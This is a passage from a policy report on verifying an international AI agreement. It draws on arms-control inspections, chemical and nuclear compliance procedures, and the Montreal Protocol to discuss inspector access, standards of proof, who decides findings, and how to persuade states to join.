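| Type of inspection | Chance of detection | Value of exposed secrets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
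| Satellites and sales records only | 0.1 | 1 | Too weak to deter cheating |
| Visits limited to agreed items | 0.3 | 6 | Acceptable to both sides |
| Free access to the whole laboratory | 0.8 | 25 | Too revealing |

If the developer also did military work in the same building, limited visits might expose secrets worth 15, and none of the three options would work.

According to the model, states will do without inspections if their own spies and satellites can detect cheating. If not, they will accept inspections only if these reveal little else, and will otherwise reach no agreement. The model also implies that if inspections exposed no other secrets, states could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat. Coe and Vaynman compare these predictions with several negotiations.

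| Negotiation | Could states detect cheating by themselves? | Danger from inspections | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large warships, 1922 and 1930 | Yes, because shipyards were easy to watch | Not relevant | Limits without inspections |
| Air and land forces between the world wars | No | High | No agreement |
| Long-range missiles, 1972 | Yes, by satellite | Not relevant | Limits without inspections |
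| Medium-range missiles, 1987 | No | Low, after negotiators narrowed the inspections | Ban with inspections |
| Iraq's weapons programmes, 1990–2003 | No | High | No lasting agreement, then war |

Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of his security service. That service both hid weapons programmes and protected him. The CIA had reportedly used earlier inspections to contact people plotting against him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he still had weapons.

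Coe and Vaynman judge the danger from inspections largely by what officials said at the time, but officials can cite secrecy when they dislike an agreement for other reasons. In the 1980s, Soviet leaders concluded that their military opposed inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect its strength. An AI organisation could ask a reluctant state which kind of secret a particular check would expose, and redesign the check if the objection is genuine.

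### Why AI is a hard case

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) attribute this to two properties. *Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, and *integration* is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspections must be intrusive when distinguishability is low, and they expose more secrets when integration is high.

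Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies, some of them in more than one period. In five cases, the technology was widely used and its military and civilian uses were hard to tell apart: cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and space technology since 1970. They call this combination a "dead zone", and the main agreement they found there, the Biological Weapons Convention, has serious verification problems. Military and civilian nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, but nuclear technology has few uses. States could accept inspections of their reactors because the inspections reveal little about their tanks and aircraft.

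They expect AI to fall in the dead zone, but their study left out technologies that only support weapons, such as microprocessors, so the forecast goes beyond the cases they tested. It also concerns military AI. Under a limit on all large training runs, inspectors would not have to tell military from civilian work. They would only have to tell training from inference, which power meters may be able to do. AI's high integration remains a problem under any rule. Harack and colleagues also list the trade-off among the main challenges for AI verification.

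States may be able to make different uses of a technology easier to tell apart. Coe and Vaynman credit satellites for the 1972 missile limits, but Vaynman and Volpe credit the move of military missiles into underground silos while space rockets stayed on open launch pads, which made the two easier to tell apart. If Vaynman and Volpe are right, an AI agreement could deliberately create a similar difference by requiring separate buildings for training and inference.

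The trade-off is also more severe for some secrets than for others. *Model weights*, the numbers a model learns in training, are very valuable because anyone who copies them has the model. A trillion weights stored at one byte each would fit on a portable drive. But inspectors rarely need to read the weights, since a computer can compare their digital fingerprint with the one recorded during testing.

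Training methods are harder to protect. Inspectors who re-run part of a training job need the developer's code, and they may be able to memorise a good idea if it is short enough. Military workloads are harder still, because even the amount and timing of computing could show that an agency is preparing an operation. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists access, verification and security among the concerns that could complicate the US-China talks on AI safety.

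### Managed access and challenge inspections

*Managed access* lets inspectors answer their question while the host hides unrelated secrets. Its best-known use is in *challenge inspections* for chemical weapons. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* article, any member can demand an inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The treaty's executive council can stop it only if three-quarters of all its members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither of the two states involved can vote. The inspection therefore goes ahead unless opposition is broad, which is a good rule for an AI organisation to copy.

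The timetable is in an annex, the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*.

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| At the start | A member names the site, the suspected violation and its reasons |
| At least 12 hours before the team lands | The host learns which site the team will inspect |
| 12 hours after landing | The host starts recording every vehicle that leaves the site |
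| 36 hours after landing | The host brings the team to the edge of the site |
| 108 hours after landing | The host lets the team in, after any negotiation over the boundary |
| 84 hours of inspection | The team finishes, unless the host agrees to an extension |
| 72 hours after the team's return | The team submits a preliminary report |
| 20 days after the inspection | The host sees a draft and can ask the staff to remove unrelated secrets |
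| 30 days after the inspection | The team submits its final report, which goes to all members |

Inside the site, the host can remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can limit chemical analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present, or have inspectors choose a set number of buildings at random to inspect. In exceptional cases, it can admit only one inspector to a room. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the question in another way, for instance by partly lifting a cover or letting an inspector look in from the doorway. The inspection report records how much access the team received.

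Suppose inspectors suspect that an undeclared training run is under way in one hall of a data centre, and the host says the work there is military. Under the same rules, the host could cover the screens but would have to offer other evidence, such as power readings or a look at the cables between randomly chosen racks. If the readings showed a pattern typical of training, the host would have to explain it or accept a report that the question remained open.

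The timetable for chemical inspections would be too slow for AI. The notice and the wait for entry can add up to five days, but an operator can stop a training job and delete its records within minutes, and is less likely to leave traces than a chemical producer. AI developers would therefore have to lodge digital fingerprints of their records with the organisation every day, so that inspectors could detect later changes.

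States have never tested the chemical procedure in a real dispute. According to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), no member had requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997. Members have asked for other kinds of mission, including in Syria. Preparations are also incomplete, because 51 members had not told the organisation where inspectors could enter their territory.

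The treaty's own rules may discourage requests. A state that asks for an inspection has to give the information behind its suspicion, which could expose a spy. If the inspection found nothing, it would embarrass the accuser and help any state that had successfully hidden a violation. The organisation's staff cannot start an investigation themselves (OPCW, 2025). The threat of an inspection may still have deterred some violations, but there is no good way to tell. An AI organisation would do better to let its staff order inspections and to choose some sites at random, so that a visit does not amount to an accusation.

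### The biological weapons protocol

A similar plan for biological weapons failed even though it included managed access. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans these weapons but has no inspection system. From 1995, its members negotiated a protocol to add one. By 2001 the chairman had a draft under which states would declare relevant laboratories and factories, accept some random visits and allow investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected the draft that July, and the other members did not go ahead on their own.

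The American government said that the protocol would put biodefence and commercial secrets at risk without catching cheats. The technical part of this argument is plausible, because the same equipment can grow microbes for a vaccine or a weapon, and a laboratory can clean it before inspectors arrive. The argument also fits Vaynman and Volpe's theory, which places modern biotechnology in the dead zone.

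Other explanations are political. American drug companies opposed random visits, whereas the chemical industry had helped to shape its own inspection system. The Bush administration was sceptical of multilateral agreements and had already rejected the Kyoto Protocol on climate change that year. In September 2001, the press revealed secret American biodefence projects, and critics suspected that the government had wanted to keep inspectors away from them. Some other states were also unhappy with the draft, particularly over export controls, so it might have failed even with American support.

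European governments with large drug industries were willing to accept the protocol, so secrecy alone does not fully explain why the United States rejected it. But the United States had more to lose because its biotechnology industry and biodefence programme were larger. It would be in a similar position under an AI agreement. Trial inspections at willing companies, held before governments settle the text, would show which objections could be resolved by better procedures.

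### Devices and proofs that reveal only the answer

An *information barrier* measures something secret but shows inspectors only the answer to an agreed question. American negotiators devised one for the 1987 missile treaty. Coe and Vaynman describe it as a sensor at a factory exit that would show whether a missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed equipment to measure plutonium from a weapon and display only a red or green light, but they never used it in real inspections.

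Both sides have to trust the device. The host worries that it records too much, and the inspectors worry that the host has rigged it to indicate compliance. One solution is to build 20 identical devices together and let each side take some apart. If five are rigged and inspectors open ten at random, they have a 98 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only one is rigged, the chance falls to 50 per cent, so this method cannot replace guarding the devices during manufacture.

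Inspectors can learn secrets even from yes-or-no answers if they ask enough questions. For example, if an inspector can ask whether a developer's computing total exceeds any figure she chooses, she can halve the range of possible totals with each question. After 20 answers, the range would be about a millionth of its original width. The agreement should therefore fix the questions in advance and limit how often inspectors can ask them.

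For AI, jointly built power meters and network taps could work this way. A meter would report only whether it had detected training, and would keep the full power record sealed unless an alarm led to an investigation. A tap would need stronger protection because it copies the developer's data and would be an effective spying device if someone broke into it.

A secure room, such as the neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues propose, would need computers with no outside connection and guards who search everyone leaving. The host would also want to know that the computers had kept no copy of its model. Amodo mentions *proof of secure erasure* as a supporting technology for verification. In one version, the host fills a machine's entire memory with random data and then asks for the data back. If the machine returns all of it correctly and has no hidden memory, it has no room left for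 a copy of the model.

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose you want to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls have different colours, without telling him which is which. He hides them behind his back, chooses at random whether to swap them, then shows them to you again and asks whether he did. If the balls were identical, you could only guess, and your chance of being right 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million.

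A developer could use the same principle to prove that a secret model with a recorded fingerprint produced a particular answer. But such a proof generally takes far more computing than the original work, so it suits spot checks better than whole training runs. Like re-running, it covers only work that the developer declares.

### Choosing and controlling the inspectors

Most of these procedures still depend on people. The Chemical Weapons Convention excludes nationals of both the accusing and the inspected state from a challenge inspection. The accusing state may send an observer if the inspected state agrees, and the inspection report records any refusal. An AI organisation could copy these rules, although excluding Americans and Chinese from inspections of each other's laboratories would rule out many of the best experts. Specialists from other countries could inspect the site, then remove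 the inspected state's secrets from any technical questions before sending them to a wider group.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *General Rules of Verification*, every member receives the inspectors' names, nationalities and qualifications and has 30 days to reject any of them without giving a reason. It can object later, but it cannot remove anyone from a team once it has received notice of the inspection. The right to reject inspectors protects hosts from suspected spies, but a state can abuse it to exclude the most capable ones. In 2023, Iran barred about a third of the most experienced IAEA inspectors working there. An AI organisation could let each state reject a fixed share of the list, perhaps a fifth, and require reasons for any further refusals.

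Vetting is difficult because an inspector's own government knows her best but may also be the one that wants her to spy. The organisation should therefore run its own checks on inspectors' finances and past employers. It should repeat these checks, because an intelligence service can recruit an inspector after she starts work. Pairing inspectors from different countries and limiting each to one developer would reduce the damage a single spy could do.

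Inspectors also take what they know with them when they leave. OPCW generally limits inspectors to seven years of service, but it reports that this makes it hard to keep the necessary skills, and since November 2024 it has been able to rehire former inspectors. In AI, a *cooling-off period* could stop inspectors from joining a developer for a year or two after they leave, by which time many of the methods they saw would be out of date. The organisation would probably have to pay them during this period. One year's pay after three years' service would add about a third to their salary costs.

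Punishing leaks is difficult because inspectors have immunity similar to that of diplomats. The head of the chemical weapons organisation can waive this immunity when it would obstruct justice. The convention has an annex on confidential information, which is as legally binding as the main articles, according to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*. But the annex exempts the organisation from liability for leaks by its staff. Under the same rule, a developer that lost a method worth billions of dollars could not claim compensation from an AI organisation. Members of an AI organisation could make such leaks a crime in their own law, promise to waive immunity in serious cases and set up a compensation fund. The criminal penalties should not apply to an inspector who reports a violation to the organisation through its official channels.

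### Secrets that would remain exposed

Once an inspector has learned a training method, no penalty can make them forget it. Machines can compare fingerprints and re-run declared work without showing anyone the code, but a person has to read the code if the results do not match. A dishonest government could raise a false alarm to get that access.

Test results can be sensitive too. If a report shows that a model can break into well-defended networks, rivals learn what its owner can do, and the details may help criminals. Even a pass-or-fail result against the agreed limit reveals something about a state's capabilities.

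Refusing an inspection can also reveal secrets. If a host accepts inspections in nine halls and invokes national security in the tenth, its rivals can infer that the tenth holds sensitive work. The host could hide which halls are sensitive by sometimes refusing access to ordinary ones, but inspectors would then learn less everywhere. Moving military work to separate, exempt buildings would protect it better, but would create the same loophole as any military exemption.

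## Deciding whether a state has complied

Inspectors at a data centre may find an odd power reading and one hall they cannot enter. Somebody then has to decide whether the state has broken the agreement, and the state will probably dispute the decision. Members will find it easier to agree on rules for making that decision before any state has been accused.

### What inspectors must detect, and how soon

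The IAEA starts from a *significant quantity*, which is roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one nuclear bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The *conversion time* is how long the state would need to turn the material into metal parts for the bomb. The table's figures for both come from the IAEA's glossary. Its figures for the *timeliness goals*, which set how soon inspectors should notice a loss, are older. Cochran (2005) quoted them in *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* from the edition of the glossary then in use.

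| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal (2005) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | The same | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

Inspectors also set a target probability of detecting such a loss. The IAEA usually uses 20, 50 or 90 per cent. In the earlier example of an owner missing 1,000 of its 100,000 AI chips, inspectors would need to check 23, 70 or 230 randomly chosen chips, respectively.

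Cochran objected that a month is too long when a state can make bomb parts from metal in 7 to 10 days. He added that even a month would be too short for diplomacy, since the IAEA's staff could hardly finish their report in that time. He also thought the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium were about eight times too large.

For AI, the nearest equivalent to a significant quantity is the compute needed to train a system beyond the agreed limit. Unlike the plutonium needed for a bomb, which stays much the same over decades, the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling. Suppose training such a system takes 10²⁶ operations today, and better algorithms cut that by two-thirds each year. A violator who now needs 10,000 Blackwell chips for 116 days would, after two years, need only about 1,100 for the same period. The organisation's testers would therefore have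 to recalculate the compute figure every few months.

A finished model is harder to account for than plutonium. If a thief takes 8 kilograms of plutonium, the store is 8 kilograms short, but a thief who copies a model leaves the original in place. The thief needs only one copy and can have it running within hours with the necessary chips. An inventory would not reveal the theft, so inspectors would have to look for serious security failures, such as a large unexplained transfer of data.

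Detection is timely only if it leaves members time to decide and respond. If power meters trigger an alert on day 2 of the 12-day training run worked out earlier, and members need three days to respond, they must decide by day 9. The IAEA usually sends a state the results of an inspection within 60 days, which is enough time for the site to finish five such runs.

### How much proof is enough

When few parties cheat, a flagged declaration is much weaker evidence of cheating than it seems. Suppose 1 per cent of declarations are false, and a check flags 90 per cent of the false ones and 5 per cent of the honest ones. Out of 10,000 declarations, it would flag 90 of the 100 false ones and 495 of the 9,900 honest ones. Only 90 of the 585 flagged declarations, or about 15 per cent, would be false.

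If inspectors run a second, independent check with the same accuracy on everyone flagged, it will flag 81 of the 90 cheats and about 25 of the 495 honest parties. About 77 per cent of those flagged twice will therefore be cheats.

The second figure depends heavily on whether the two checks make errors independently. An unusual cooling system that causes a false reading on one power meter may cause one on the next too. The table assumes the second check still catches 90 per cent of the cheats, and varies only how often that check repeats a false alarm.

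| Chance that the second check repeats a false alarm | Share of twice-flagged parties at fault |
|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 77% |
| 20% | 45% |
| 50% | 25% |

The IAEA notes that repeating a measurement reduces random error but not systematic error, which distorts every reading in the same way. A second sign of possible non-compliance is therefore most useful when it comes from a different kind of evidence than the first, such as chip records or an employee's report.

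Flags are also more reliable when checks raise fewer false alarms or are better targeted. The IAEA generally sets its false-alarm rate at about 1 per cent, and at that rate 48 per cent of parties flagged once in the example would be at fault. If inspectors checked only parties about whom they had received credible tips, and 10 per cent of those were cheating, 67 per cent of parties flagged once would be at fault, even at the original 5 per cent false-alarm rate.

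How much proof the organisation needs depends on the action it is considering. Let W be the harm from acting against an honest state, and M the harm from failing to act against a cheating one. Acting does less harm on average than not acting when the probability that the state is at fault exceeds W/(W + M). A request for records does an honest state little harm, so if W is a ninth of M, the threshold is 10 per cent and one flag is enough. For a public finding, the two harms might be equal, which raises the threshold to 50 per cent and requires two independent flags. If a severe penalty would make W nine times M, the threshold is 90 per cent, and even two independent flags are not enough.

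Existing organisations do not define their standards of proof numerically. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, says the usual standard in international fact-finding is the balance of probabilities, meaning that a violation is more likely than not. OPCW (2023) says that international fact-finding bodies consistently use "reasonable grounds", which lawyers generally treat as a lower standard. An AI agreement should specify the standard for each kind of decision, because otherwise a state that loses will argue that the organisation chose the wrong one.

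Nuclear agreements also allow a finding when the IAEA is "not able to verify" that a state has kept its material out of weapons. Carlson, in *Defining Noncompliance*, explains that this matters because a state close to exposure is likely to keep inspectors out and then dispute whether refusing access is a violation. He argues that once inspectors have found something significant that the state failed to declare, the state should have to show that its purpose was peaceful. The same rule would suit AI, because the state and its developers hold most of the records.

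Inspectors may be unable to verify compliance for reasons that are not the state's fault. In 2026, Iran said that American and Israeli air strikes had made safe access to its nuclear sites impossible. The strikes could explain why inspections did not take place afterwards, but not the lack of cooperation since 2019, for which the IAEA's board had already faulted Iran. An AI organisation should be able to report that it has reached no conclusion. It should turn that result into a finding against the state only if the state caused the difficulty and let a deadline pass.

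### Grading the findings

If the organisation treats every mistake as a violation, its members will soon stop paying attention. The IAEA's staff first record an "implementation issue" that needs an explanation, then decide whether it could be an "anomaly", such as tampering with a camera or denying access. Only a few cases reach the board as possible non-compliance. An AI organisation could use four grades.

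| Grade | Example | Who handles it |
|---|---|---|
| Clerical error | A data centre reports 10,010 chips instead of 10,100 and corrects the figure when asked | The staff, who close the case |
| Deficiency | A regulator carries out only eight of twelve required inspections | The staff, who agree a correction plan with the state |
| Serious breach | A developer hides a training run above the limit | The body that makes formal findings |
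| Refusal of access | A state closes a hall to inspectors and offers no other evidence | The same body, after a short deadline |

Refusing inspection needs its own grade because inspectors cannot tell how serious the hidden activity is. If refusal counted only as a deficiency, a state with a serious breach to hide would have an incentive to refuse.

Small errors can also add up to a large one. If honest mistakes are as likely to overstate a chip count as to understate it, the chance that ten would all understate it is 1 in 1,024. The staff should therefore review each state's errors together. A mistake that a state reports before inspectors find it should normally be graded as less serious, or the state will have a reason to keep quiet.

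The hardest distinction is between a deficiency and a serious breach, and the IAEA has no agreed definition of non-compliance. Carlson suggests asking whether the breach could contribute to a weapon, whether the state hid it, whether it forms part of a pattern, and whether the state obstructed inspectors. In 2004, inspectors reported that South Korean scientists had secretly produced small amounts of material usable in weapons. The IAEA's board expressed concern but made no formal finding, because it saw no sign of a weapons programme and accepted that the government had not known. But in 1992 it had found Romania non-compliant for the actions of a fallen dictatorship, even though the new government had disclosed them itself.

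Such differences can lead people to suspect that a state's friends affect whether it is found non-compliant. In *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, Goldschmidt called on the IAEA's board to settle what "non-compliance" means and who decides whether it has occurred. In the Arms Control Association's *Staying Credible*, Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, replies that a precise definition would be risky, because a majority could then ignore a dangerous violation that its drafters had not foreseen. He would rather build on past cases, but admits that they are hard to use as precedents because the board does not explain its decisions. An AI organisation could combine the two approaches by listing questions like Carlson's in its rules and publishing a reasoned answer to each in every case.

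### Who decides

The technical staff know the evidence best, but the governments that pay them can put pressure on them. A board of states has more authority, although its members vote with their allies in mind. A plenary of all members is more representative than a board, but it meets too rarely to stop a 12-day training run. A tribunal can give reasons and treat similar cases alike, provided governments agree to appoint its judges.

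| Organisation | Who establishes the facts | Who decides | Main way to block the process |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Inspectors and other staff | A board of 35 states, by a majority of votes cast | A veto in the UN Security Council, after the finding |
| OPCW | Fact-finding and attribution teams | A council of 41 states or all the members, usually by two-thirds if there is no consensus | Enough abstentions or opposing votes in the council |
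| World Trade Organization (WTO) | A panel, usually of three experts | All members, who adopt the report unless every one of them objects | An appeal to a body without judges |

As written, the IAEA's procedure is almost automatic. Inspectors report non-compliance to the director general, who passes the report to the board. The board then informs the Security Council of any violation it finds. Findlay (2016), in *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case*, reviewed eight cases and found that none had followed this procedure neatly. The board tends to ask for more inspections first, and support for findings has fallen over time as more members abstain.

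In the latest Iranian case, the IAEA's board had been asking Iran since 2020 to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites, some of them linked to a secret programme that ended in the early 2000s. The board did not find Iran non-compliant until 12 June 2025, and it put off deciding when to report the finding to the Security Council (IAEA, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025)). The vote was 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions (UN Geneva (2025)). Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day (The Express Tribune, *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council*).

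The board sent its report 15 months later, in September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026), little is likely to follow because Russia and China can veto sanctions. Both resolutions would have failed if they had needed support from two-thirds of the board's 35 members, or 24 votes.

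In Syria, the OPCW's fact-finding mission, set up in 2014, established whether chemical weapons had been used, but not who had used them. A separate joint team with the UN named those responsible until Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate in 2017. The following year, OPCW members got round the veto by voting to create their own attribution team, which did not depend on the Security Council. That team's first report led to the secretariat's first accusation that a member had used chemical weapons, according to The Trench's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*.

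WTO panels are harder to block. When one government accuses another of breaking trade rules, a panel hears both sides and writes a report. The members adopt it unless they all, including the winner, agree to reject it. The weakness was the appeals body, whose judges could be appointed only by consensus. The United States refused to agree to appointments, complaining that the judges had exceeded their powers and missed deadlines. By December 2019 the body had too few judges to hear new cases. A losing government could then block a ruling by appealing, as Indonesia did in 2022 after the European Union won a case about nickel exports.

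An AI organisation could use the strongest part of each system. Its staff would gather the evidence, and a standing panel of experts from countries not involved in the dispute would decide the facts and the grade. The board could overturn the panel only by a two-thirds majority, with the accuser and the accused excluded from the vote. On a board of 20, overturning a finding would take 12 of the 18 eligible votes. If the board instead had to approve each finding by two-thirds, 7 opposing votes or abstentions would block it.

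Appeals should concern only errors of law or procedure, and a finding should stand until an appeal succeeds. Judges could stay in office until members elect their successors by majority vote. The agreement should also specify whether a state can take a finding to arbitration. Fisher (2023) notes that this is still in question for nuclear agreements, although all of them contain procedures for settling disputes.

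The United States and China may refuse to join an organisation that can make a finding against them without their consent. The IAEA is a partial precedent, because its conclusions about the five recognised nuclear powers cover only selected facilities (Nuclear Engineering International). The WTO is a better one, since both countries accepted its panels and lost cases before them, though the United States later disabled the appeals body. The founders could offer the two governments a veto over collective penalties but not over findings, so that each would still learn whether the other had cheated.

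Some critics want technical experts to make findings and politicians to deal only with the consequences. In 2009 an international commission on nuclear disarmament recommended something close to this for the IAEA. Jenkins defends political judgement in his Arms Control Association article because it allows time for diplomacy. In 2003 the IAEA's board put off a finding against Iran after Iran promised to suspend uranium enrichment, and it made the finding in 2005 after that deal broke down. A two-year delay would be far too long for AI. The board of an AI organisation should make its finding without waiting for diplomacy, but it could delay penalties for a fixed period while talks continue.

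### Replies, publication and dissent

An accused state may have an innocent explanation, and inspectors make mistakes. According to Findlay, nuclear agreements require the board to give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure the board. But without a deadline, a state can use this right to delay a finding for years. In an urgent case, the organisation could make a quick provisional finding and a full one later. The times in the table are illustrative.

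| Time after the alarm | Step |
|---|---|
| 12 hours | The staff send the state their evidence and tell it to preserve its records |
| 2 days | The state replies and offers access or other evidence |
| 4 days | The panel makes a provisional finding |
| 6 days | The board's chance to overturn the provisional finding ends |
| 30 days | The panel publishes its full finding and reasons |
| 90 days | The appeal judges rule |

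If the alarm came on day 2 of a 12-day training run, this would leave about four days to stop the run. The staff might have to withhold a witness's name or a sensor's position, but the state should receive enough evidence to answer the accusation. The panel should not base a finding on secret intelligence that the state has had no chance to contest.

Chemical weapons investigations can be much slower. The OPCW (2022) mission reported in February 2022 on an attack in October 2016. The attack on the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018 killed 43 people, and the attribution team published its conclusion in January 2023 (UN News, *‘Reasonable grounds’ to believe Syrian Government was behind deadly chlorine gas attack*). The team investigated from January 2021 to December 2022 (OPCW), so more than half of the delay came before it started work. A permanent team with money set aside for investigations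 would avoid much of that delay. Late findings may still help deter future violations, but they cannot stop a training run or recall a copied model.

The organisation should keep early alarms confidential because, in the base-rate example, about 85 per cent of the parties first flagged would be innocent. But secrecy will not last long. The IAEA board voted in a closed session in September 2026, but diplomats gave the result to the Associated Press, which had also seen the draft resolution. A fixed publication date would give officials less reason to leak and would prevent the board from withholding an inconvenient report. The board set a good example with its 2025 resolution, which it published along with the director general's reports on Iran.

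Disagreement among the experts should be public too. After the OPCW's 2019 fact-finding report on Douma, leaked documents showed that some staff disputed its conclusions. An inquiry found that two former inspectors had breached confidentiality, and the organisation's head stood by the report, but Russia and Syria used the leaks to attack it. A published dissent with a reply from the majority would have let readers compare the arguments sooner. WTO panel members can dissent anonymously, which makes it harder for their governments to punish them.

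### Pressure on the secretariat

Governments can influence a finding before it reaches a vote. Findlay reports that in 2003 the Bush administration pressed the IAEA's staff to describe Iran's conduct as "non-compliance", hoping to send the case to the Security Council. Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran and did not want a finding yet. Lawyers advised the director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, that he could choose his words, and he wrote of "breaches" instead. Carlson interprets the rules more strictly, saying that inspectors decide whether to report a violation and the director general must pass their report on.

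The head of an organisation can also apply pressure. Jenkins recalls that ElBaradei openly opposed a finding against Iran in 2005, and thinks there would have been none if ElBaradei had made the decision. But a director who resists powerful members may lose the job. In 2002, the United States led a successful campaign to remove José Bustani, the first head of the OPCW, over what it called poor management. Bustani said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty.

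An AI organisation could give its director a single long term, so that nobody can offer or withhold reappointment, and allow dismissal only for misconduct that an independent tribunal has confirmed. The inspectors' report should go to the panel and the director at the same time. The director could add comments but not change or delay the report. The staff would log every contact with a government about an open case and publish the log with the finding.

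## Getting states to join and accept monitoring

Procedures for judging members don't apply to states that never join, and stricter procedures give states more reason to stay out. How to persuade a state to join depends on why it refuses.

### Three reasons to refuse

Frontier states, chiefly the United States and China, fear that limits or inspections would make them lose a lead or leave them permanently behind. Most other states have no lead to lose, but they may refuse because a regulator costs money and they see little reason to pay for one when most of the technology and profit belongs to other countries. A *hold-out*, such as state C in the opening example, stays outside because it can attract developers and data centres that find the members' rules too strict.

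| Group | What could persuade it | What would make little difference |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier states | Proof that rivals accept the same limits, protection for secrets, security assurances | Money and training |
| States that want access and money | Funds, technical help, use of models and chips, later deadlines | Promises about the balance of power |
| Hold-outs | The loss of customers and chips unless they join | Advice on how to regulate |

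Technical help can go beyond advice. After a 2016 ICAO audit of Kyrgyzstan found a serious safety problem, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained Kyrgyz staff on site, and three other countries donated courses, according to Trager and colleagues. An AI organisation could lend testers in the same way.

Information about incidents could appeal to all three groups, because an early warning is as useful to a frontier state as to a small one. But if the organisation kept urgent warnings from non-members, criminals could use the reported weakness to break into a non-member's networks and attack members from there. The organisation could instead send urgent warnings to everyone and reserve detailed analysis and help with repairs for members.

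### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Every UN member now belongs to it. It uses trade limits to deter hold-outs and gives poorer states money and extra time to comply.

Without the trade limits, a state could have stayed outside the treaty, kept making CFCs and sold them to countries whose factories had closed. The table gives the limits for the first group of chemicals, from the amended text in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*.

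| Date | What members had to do |
|---|---|
| 1 January 1990 | Ban imports of the chemicals from non-members |
| By 1 January 1992 | List products that contain the chemicals, then ban imports of those products from non-members |
| 1 January 1993 | Ban exports of the chemicals to non-members |
| By 1 January 1994 | Decide whether they could also restrict goods made with the chemicals but not containing them |

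Members may exempt a non-member from these bans if they find that it fully complies with the controls and has supplied data to show this. The exemption makes the bans easier to defend, because they target conduct and a state can avoid them without joining. A member that rejects the controls on a newly added chemical counts as a non-member for that chemical. An AI organisation could copy this rule so that a state could not keep the benefits of membership while ignoring updated standards.

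Poorer states wanted help before they would join. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5*, a developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the original chemicals per person could delay compliance by ten years. In 1991 the members also set up the Multilateral Fund, which pays for new equipment and training. China joined that year and India the next.

The Multilateral Fund started with $160 million for 1991–1993. By 2025, donors had pledged $5.14 billion and the fund had paid out $3.90 billion, according to its *Pioneering environmental change*. It has helped 144 countries, and seven developing countries and seven others sit on its executive committee (IGSD's *Replenishment Report*, 2023). Recipients therefore have as many seats as donors, which makes it harder for donors to use the money for other political ends.

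The headline budgets overstate how much new money donors provide. The budget for 2024–2026 was $965 million, but the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/1* shows that new contributions were $175.2 million a year, or about $526 million. Most of the rest was left over from the previous period. The Ozone Secretariat reports that in November 2026 members agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, of which $360 million is new money, almost a third less than in 2024–2026.

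The Montreal Protocol has phased out 99.5 per cent of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but it had advantages that AI governance lacks. A few companies made CFCs, and they found affordable substitutes. Governments could therefore give up CFCs without giving up refrigerators, whereas limiting advanced AI may require them to give up some of its benefits.

Other parts of the bargain would transfer better. Spread over three years and 144 countries, $965 million is about $2.2 million per country per year. That could pay to hire and train a small team of AI regulators, but not for the computing power to test frontier systems, so the organisation would have to provide shared computing power for that. A ten-year delay would be far too long for AI. A state with no large data centres might get two years to set up its regulator, but a state that can host a frontier training run can afford to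 regulate it from the start.

### The nuclear bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, offers a less equal exchange. It recognises five nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members give up nuclear weapons and accept IAEA inspections. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers will negotiate on disarmament.

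Under the Montreal Protocol, rich and poor countries follow different schedules towards the same goal. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty divides its members into two classes and sets no date for ending the difference. Almost every state has joined anyway, partly because a state gains if its neighbours also give up nuclear weapons. But India, which called the treaty discriminatory, never joined. Neither did Pakistan or Israel, and all three have nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, then announced its withdrawal in 2003.

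India later obtained much of the reward without accepting the duties. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports, exempted India from its usual requirement that a buyer put all its nuclear sites under inspection. Members had commercial and strategic reasons for the exception, but it showed other states that an important enough hold-out could get better terms by waiting. AI exporters would be similarly tempted to make an exception for a country with a large market that refused monitoring.

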